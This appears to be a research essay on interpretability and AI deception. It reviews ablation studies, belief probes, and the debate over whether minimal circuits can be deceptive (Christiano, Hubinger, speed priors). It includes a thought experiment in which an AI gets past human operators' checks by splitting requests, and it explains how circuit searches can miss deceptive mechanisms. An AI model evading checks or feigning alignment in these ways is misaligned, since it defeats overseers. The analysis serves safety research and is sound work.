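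Deception may even belong to a system larger than the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) separate a language model, which only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, from the system around it, which picks the tokens, may use tools and may combine several models. They write that "only systems behave". Studying one model may not explain what a group of AI agents does, just as studying single birds may not explain how a flock moves. Suppose an agent plans to hide something, writes the plan to a file and reads it again later. The network may then contain little more than a pointer to the file, and we would not find the plan by searching the weights.

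Deception might also arise from parts that are each harmless. In a thought experiment from AI safety, an AI sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory, and its developers have trained it to drop any thought of deceiving them. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays occur because human operators stop to check the instructions, but its training keeps it from thinking about the checks. It therefore translates the problem into an abstract graph and searches for a path to the goal, a method that has worked on other hard problems. The solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests before the large one. This gets the large request past the operators, although the AI never had a thought that its training would have blocked.

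The argument rests on the fact that avoiding the checks helps the AI with its task. A system that is good at finding useful facts may find this one too, in a way its developers did not foresee. Its developers can't prevent this by removing the skills involved, because translating and simplifying problems is useful for almost every task. The weekday plan might well have a minimal sufficient circuit, but that circuit would consist of parts for predicting delays, translating problems and searching graphs. If we scored these parts separately for deception, they should all score close to zero.

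The story is deliberately far-fetched, and it doesn't show that deception has to work like this. Even in the story, the AI's graph has to represent the operators and how carefully each checks its requests. A monitor that could recognise this information in its abstract form might still catch the plan.

Smith and colleagues give an example from chess. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that another piece behind it can attack. A program might do this so often that its opponents learn to expect it, but have no component for discovered attacks, because each one comes out of a general search through possible moves. The example shows that a system can have a regular pattern of behaviour without having a part responsible for it, though Smith and colleagues don't think that language models work in exactly this way.

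A small circuit that reproduces every deceptive answer in a test set may also do many other things. The greater-than circuit, which researchers found using the dates of wars, also works on prices. Suppose a circuit is active in all 100 deceptive conversations in a collection and in 1 per cent of the million honest ones, where it helps the model write fiction or keep a surprise party secret. An alarm based on this circuit would go off in 10,100 conversations, and about 99 per cent of those alarms would be false. Deleting the circuit could also damage abilities that we want to keep.

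### Transistors for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how an experiment can seem to find a part responsible for a behaviour when no such part exists. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay switched on, and counted it as necessary for a game if the chip then failed to draw the game's first frame.

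| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Engineers designed the 6502 years before anyone wrote Donkey Kong, so it can't contain a transistor for that game, even though the experiment might suggest that 186 transistors each specialise in a single game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits. Suppose that Donkey Kong has to carry a digit in some addition before it draws its first frame, and the other two games do not. A fault in the carrying circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong. The experiment would correctly show that the faulty transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong in the whole chip, but the transistor's function is to help carry digits for any program that needs it. If we tested a fourth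 game, the transistor might no longer look specific to one, and Jonas and Kording doubt that their results would hold for other games.

The test ended with the first frame, so the 1,565 transistors that made no difference may matter later in a game. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors by leaving them stuck on, which may also disturb neighbouring transistors, so some failures could come from the method itself. Zero ablation can similarly disrupt a language model in ways unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

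Recording the transistors' activity was misleading too. The activity of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, even though Jonas and Kording knew these transistors had no direct role in setting it. They suspect the activity reflected different stages of the game.

Suppose we ablate each attention head of a language model and find a few that it needs to mislead a user, but not to do arithmetic or translate. These heads might keep track of what the user already knows, which the model also needs when it explains something honestly. We would miss this if we didn't test honest explanation.

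Searching for a sufficient circuit would partly avoid the problem. The smallest set of transistors that can start Donkey Kong presumably includes most of the 1,560 that all three games need, so it would look like a general-purpose computer rather than a part specialised for one game. But if we named the set after the behaviour we used to find it, we would still call it the Donkey Kong circuit.

### What a label on a part can still do

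We can still explain a system by its parts. We understand the 6502 this way, and Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contained them. We can define an adder's role in the chip because we know its inputs, its outputs and what the rest of the chip does with the result. Similarly, a heart's role of pumping blood makes sense only within a body. Williams and colleagues draw on a philosophical account in which researchers look "down, around and up", which means studying a component's own parts, its neighbours and its contribution to the larger system. In a deceptive model, we might find one component that tracks what the user believes and another that predicts how the user will react. We could then explain how the model deceives without committing the mereological fallacy of calling either component deceptive.

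Knowing where a function is located can also be useful before anyone knows how it works. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown's 2014 parable, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that all the ones with display problems have damaged video cards. This finding would help someone repair a computer, though Brown's point is that it doesn't tell us how a computer works.

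Researchers can test a label by intervening on new cases. Williams and colleagues describe how this improved the search for beliefs in language models. Early classifiers predicted from a model's internal values whether a statement was true, and some researchers concluded that the classifiers were reading the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the classifiers often relied on features that merely correlated with truth in the training data. They also argued that an internal state is a belief only if the system uses it in the right way. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then collected new data and shifted the internal values in the direction their classifier associated with truth. This made models treat false statements as true, and the opposite shift made them treat true statements as false.

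That is much better evidence than a high score on the original data, although a model can represent truth without intending to mislead anyone. A test for deception would resemble the one with the sceptical dog owner. If a component supports a deliberate attempt to mislead, its effect should change when the user already knows the truth or when misleading the user would no longer help. Causal abstraction compares interventions on a network with the same interventions on a proposed algorithm. It could make this test precise, but someone would first have to write down an algorithm for deception.

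A label may also be useful without being exact. Chemists use structural alerts to decide which molecules to test further, even though some molecules that contain an alert turn out to be harmless. Smith and colleagues are similarly practical about beliefs. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. A programmer may say that a model "thinks" a project uses one software tool when the project uses another, and correct the model by adding a line to the prompt. This description works whether or not anyone can find the belief in the weights. We could in principle describe a circuit in the same way, but a circuit that only helps to choose the next word gives us much less behaviour to predict.

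Smith and colleagues think a deception detector would be useful even if it were only slightly better than chance, for example to alert people to suspicious reasoning during safety tests. But they want evidence that it works on strategic deception before a developer uses it to justify a costly step such as pausing a deployment. That evidence would require labelled examples of strategic deception, which we don't have.

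## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive

The doubts about calling part of a network deceptive matter less when the circuit is a complete system. AI alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, have debated such circuits since 2018. In that debate, a "minimal circuit" is the smallest circuit of any kind that solves a task.

Here, the smallest circuit for a task means the smallest of all possible circuits that perform it. The meaning used so far was narrower, since Hadad and colleagues define even their strictest kind, the cardinally minimal circuit, as a part of a given network. Suppose a network computes XOR as (A OR B) AND (A NAND B). It fails if we remove any of its three gates, so its smallest sufficient part has three gates. But if we can build any circuit and XOR gates are available, one gate is enough. The circuits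 in this debate are Boolean circuits, which consist of logic gates connected without loops, and their size is the number of gates.

### Christiano's question

*Open question* (Christiano, 2018) discusses searching for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past and using it to predict the future. The search might return a "daemon", a process with its own aims that predicts well only because the search would otherwise discard it. When conditions change, the daemon might choose its predictions to serve those aims instead.

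Christiano is fairly sure this would happen in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible program and favours short ones, because the programs can use so much computation. But he suspects it wouldn't happen if we selected only for computational efficiency, so he asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon.

There is an informal argument that the smallest circuit for a task can't be deceptive. Suppose a daemon uses 1,000 gates to make its predictions and another 50 to work out whether predicting well serves its aims. If the answer is "yes" on every input in the task, we could replace the 50 gates with a fixed "yes". The new circuit would solve the task equally well and could never decide to do otherwise, so the original wasn't the smallest. More generally, any knowledge the daemon uses to solve the task must be somewhere in its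 computation, so we should be able to cut out the daemon and use the knowledge directly.

Christiano saw two obstacles to a proof. Terms such as "daemon" and "optimization" are vague, and the parts of a circuit can be extremely tangled. In the worst case, someone could scramble the circuit cryptographically, and then no efficient procedure could turn it into a smaller one that still works. As a commenter pointed out, a proof only has to show that the smaller circuit exists, but the most natural way to do that is to construct it.

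### Which daemons the argument covers

Another commenter gave human evolution as an example. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but people want tasty food and friends, which used to help them reproduce. A small circuit that had to match people's reproductive success would probably pursue food and friends directly, because working out each time why they help would take more gates. It would also keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer help.

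Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An "upstream" daemon has goals that usually lead it to succeed at the task, as people do in this example. A "downstream" daemon has some other goal and solves the task as a means to it. The informal argument works only for downstream daemons, because their reasoning about whether to cooperate is an extra step that we could cut.

It is also hard to define a daemon as a circuit that optimises more than the task requires. Suppose the task is to predict the actions of a skilled agent who sometimes makes random mistakes. The smallest circuit that predicts well enough won't store the mistakes, so it will pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the agent does.

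Another commenter proposed a counterexample from game-playing. To beat an opponent, we train a circuit to predict their moves, so the circuit contains a model of someone who wants us to lose. This seems unfair as a counterexample because we asked for such a model, so the commenter also supposes that the opponent knows the later games will differ from the training games. During training, the opponent imitates a player who looks for strategies to which our best reply leaves us open to a strong counter-attack. The smallest accurate circuit then contains this imitated player. We win the training games but lose the later ones, because the player inside the circuit misleads us.

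The example shows that a smallest circuit can contain a hostile agent, but the agent was already part of what the circuit had to predict. It doesn't show whether the smallest circuit for a task without such an agent could also contain one.

### Hubinger's construction

Evan Hubinger worked on this question at OpenAI, with guidance from Christiano. The background is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that is itself an optimiser, with an objective that may differ from the one used in training. Such a model is *deceptively aligned* if it pursues the training objective only as a means to achieving its own objective.

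Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, calls a model "deceptive" if it behaves well in training but generalises in a way that causes a malign failure. This covers more than the strategic deception that Smith and colleagues want to detect, since it doesn't require an attempt to make anyone believe something false.

A task T consists of states, actions, rules for how an episode starts and how actions change the state, and rewards. A policy π chooses an action in each state, and V(π, T) is the total reward it can expect. C(π, x) is true if π behaves deceptively in state x, and π counts as deceptive if this is true of at least one state. The construction then goes as follows:

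1. Take a set of n tasks. Let L be the smallest circuit whose average reward over them is at least B.
2. Assume that L works by searching for a good policy for the task it faces and then running that policy.
3. Assume that on one of the tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.
4. Merge the tasks into a single task T*. Each episode of T* picks one of the old tasks at random and stays in it until the end, with the old rewards.
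5. The expected reward on T* is the average over the old tasks, V(π, T*) = (1/n) × Σ V(π, T). A circuit therefore reaches B on T* exactly when it reaches an average of B on the set, so L is also the smallest circuit for T*.
6. T* contains the states in which L behaves deceptively, so the smallest circuit for T* is deceptive.

For example, if a circuit scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 on three tasks, its expected reward on the merged task is 0.90. This circuit, like every other, either passes at B = 0.90 in both cases or fails in both.

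### The assumptions do the work

The merging is correct, but it proves very little. One commenter noted that the proof uses no property of C, so we could replace "behaves deceptively" with any other description of a policy, such as "wastes electricity". The proof doesn't use the assumption about searching either. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task is deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than it looks, and replied that the search assumption is meant to make the third step plausible.

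The argument therefore depends most on its second step, that the smallest circuit performs a search. Hubinger's example is a set of tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data". People solve such tasks by training a model on the data, and the fastest solution may well do the same. The obvious alternative is a lookup table that stores the answers. If a table needs 20 gates for each problem, and a learning algorithm needs a million gates however many problems there are, the learning algorithm is smaller when there are more than 50,000 problems.

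A commenter objected that we use machine learning only because we don't know how to write the solution down. They argued that selecting for efficiency should replace a search with its result, just as it should remove a daemon's extra reasoning. With several tasks, the circuit could check which one it faces and run a ready-made policy for it. Hubinger replied that for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, it is hard to imagine anything much better than gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The commenter accepted that a table can't handle unlimited inputs, but still expected a combination of good rules to beat a general search.

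Part of this disagreement came from treating the smallest circuit as the fastest program. A program can read one entry of a huge table without reading the rest, so a table can be fast, but a circuit needs gates for every entry. A program that runs for t steps can be converted into a circuit whose size grows no faster than about t². A search of a million steps would need roughly a trillion gates, while a table with an answer for every 60-bit input has about a million trillion entries. A search circuit can therefore be much smaller than a full table, but nobody has shown that it is smaller than every set of clever rules.

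The third step, that the search finds a deceptive policy, relies on the fact that the cheapest search doesn't necessarily find the cheapest policy. Suppose a circuit tries every program up to a certain length, and two programs would do well on the training data:

| | Deceptive program | Honest program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 bits | 12 bits |
| Running time | 1,200 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Programs up to that length | 2,046 | 8,190 |
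| Total steps to test them all | about 2.5 million | about 8.2 million |

The honest program is faster, but finding it takes more than three times as much computation, so the smallest circuit uses the deceptive one. These numbers are invented, and we could just as easily make the honest program shorter. Hubinger expects the deceptive program to be shorter because very short programs for hard tasks are likely to be powerful optimisers with simple objectives, and few simple objectives match what we want. Many of these optimisers could also gain from behaving well until training has selected them. This argument is plausible but unproven, and the construction assumes it.

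Even if we accept both assumptions, the construction shows only that at least one such task exists, not how common such tasks are. It also doesn't show that training finds smallest circuits. Training adjusts the weights of a network whose size is usually fixed, so it doesn't compare circuits of different sizes. Hubinger says the example doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning systems, and concludes that penalising computation can't be the whole solution to deceptive alignment, though it might be part of one.

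### Is the search for small circuits to blame?

Christiano found the construction a reasonably convincing answer to the original question, but then asked whether the search for a minimal circuit can itself cause deception or is always an "innocent bystander". It seems to be a bystander in Hubinger's example, because the outer search finds a circuit that honestly attempts the task. The deceptive policy comes from a second search that this circuit runs, which isn't required to look for small circuits.

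If the outer search is safe, we might get the circuit to use the same search method internally. Suppose a model M makes a long-range forecast by searching for a second model, X, and reporting what X predicts. People can't check the forecast directly, so they judge it by how M found X. If they know that a search with a penalty on computation is safer, they will prefer forecasts from a model found that way, and training will push M towards the safer search. Christiano was unsure whether this could work at every level, but thought it plausible enough that the counterexample shouldn't put people off the approach.

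A later project under Hubinger's mentorship looked for a measure of size whose guarantee would extend to inner searches. One candidate allowed each gate to send its output to only one place, so that the circuit forms a tree. Separate tasks then can't share gates, and if the part for one task were larger than necessary, the whole circuit would be too. But ordinary circuits depend on sharing. A standard one-bit adder has five gates, one of which feeds two others, and without sharing it needs a sixth. In larger circuits the number of extra gates can be enormous, and the restriction would probably also prevent the circuit from generalising. The project found no measure that was clearly practical.

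### Penalising both length and time

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) doubts Hubinger's proof and argues that a combination of two pressures, towards short programs and towards fast ones, would usually favour honesty. It compares three designs:

- An honest optimiser stores a good approximation of the training objective and pursues it.
- A fast deceptive optimiser stores the same approximation, a secret objective, and a check for whether training is over. The check might look for the factors of a 2048-bit number that nobody is known to have factored.
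- A simple deceptive optimiser stores only a simple objective of its own. In every episode, it has to work out that it should behave well for now and what the training objective is.

The fast deceptive design is longer and slower than the honest one, so the honest one wins however length and time are weighted. The simple deceptive design is shorter but slower than the honest one, so the result depends on the weighting. Suppose it saves 100 bits but needs 1,000 extra steps. If each step counts as 0.05 bits, the extra time adds 50 bits and the deceptive design wins. If each step counts as 0.2 bits, the extra time adds 200 bits and the honest design wins. The post suggests starting training with little computing time per action and adding more only until the model performs well.

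The argument relies on the intuition that storing a fact is usually more efficient than rediscovering it. It also assumes that the model must redo its reasoning in each episode, whereas a model that can remember its conclusions needs to reason only once. For Hubinger's case, in which the most efficient solution contains another search, the post discusses a chain of ever faster searches but expresses doubt that training would favour one, partly because nothing similar seems to occur in nature. This is a reason to think such tasks are rare, but it doesn't invalidate the proof.

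In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith also considers the extra reasoning that a scheming model has to do, and calls it the main argument against schemers that focuses on a model's final properties. Christiano and colleagues similarly hoped that penalising computation might favour models that answer honestly, as Hubinger discusses in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). A model that looks up what it knows should need less computation than one that simulates what a person would say.

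A strong penalty could also make models worse. As models grow, their errors on new data often fall, rise to a peak near the size that just fits the training data, and then fall again. Hubinger warns that choosing the fastest model that fits would give us a model at that peak. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a review of these proposals, adds that it is unclear how well notions of speed defined for circuits and other abstract machines apply to neural networks.

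### Minimal parts of trained networks

Hubinger's result doesn't apply directly to the circuits that interpretability researchers extract, because the size of a sufficient part of a trained network is compared only with that of other parts of the same network. This makes the second assumption easier to meet in one respect. If a network can solve a task only by an internal search, every sufficient part must contain that search, even if a smaller set of rules outside the network would also solve the task. But training would first have to produce such a network, and the construction gives no evidence that it does. Training for sparsity favours small circuits but isn't guaranteed to find the smallest.

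Christiano's cutting argument also applies to circuits found by ablation, so a minimal circuit can omit a deceptive mechanism that the network contains. Suppose a network gives an honest answer when an internal node is 1 and a misleading one when it is 0, and the node is 1 on all the inputs used to find the circuit. Mean or resample ablation would leave the node at 1, so the search can discard it and everything that computes it, just as Christiano replaced the daemon's reasoning with a fixed "yes". The minimal circuit then always answers honestly, but the full network still gives misleading answers when the node is 0. Zero ablation would change the answers, so the search would have to keep the node. A benign minimal circuit is therefore weak evidence that the network is benign, especially under mean or resample ablation.

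A minimal circuit can also be hard to understand. Making a circuit as small as possible favours reusing gates for several purposes, which makes it harder to give each gate a single meaning. If the circuit contains a learning algorithm, even a perfect account of its gates would explain only how it searches for a policy. In Hubinger's example, the deceptive policy exists only as values passing through the gates once the circuit receives the data for that task, so we would have to study what the search finds as well as the circuit that runs it.
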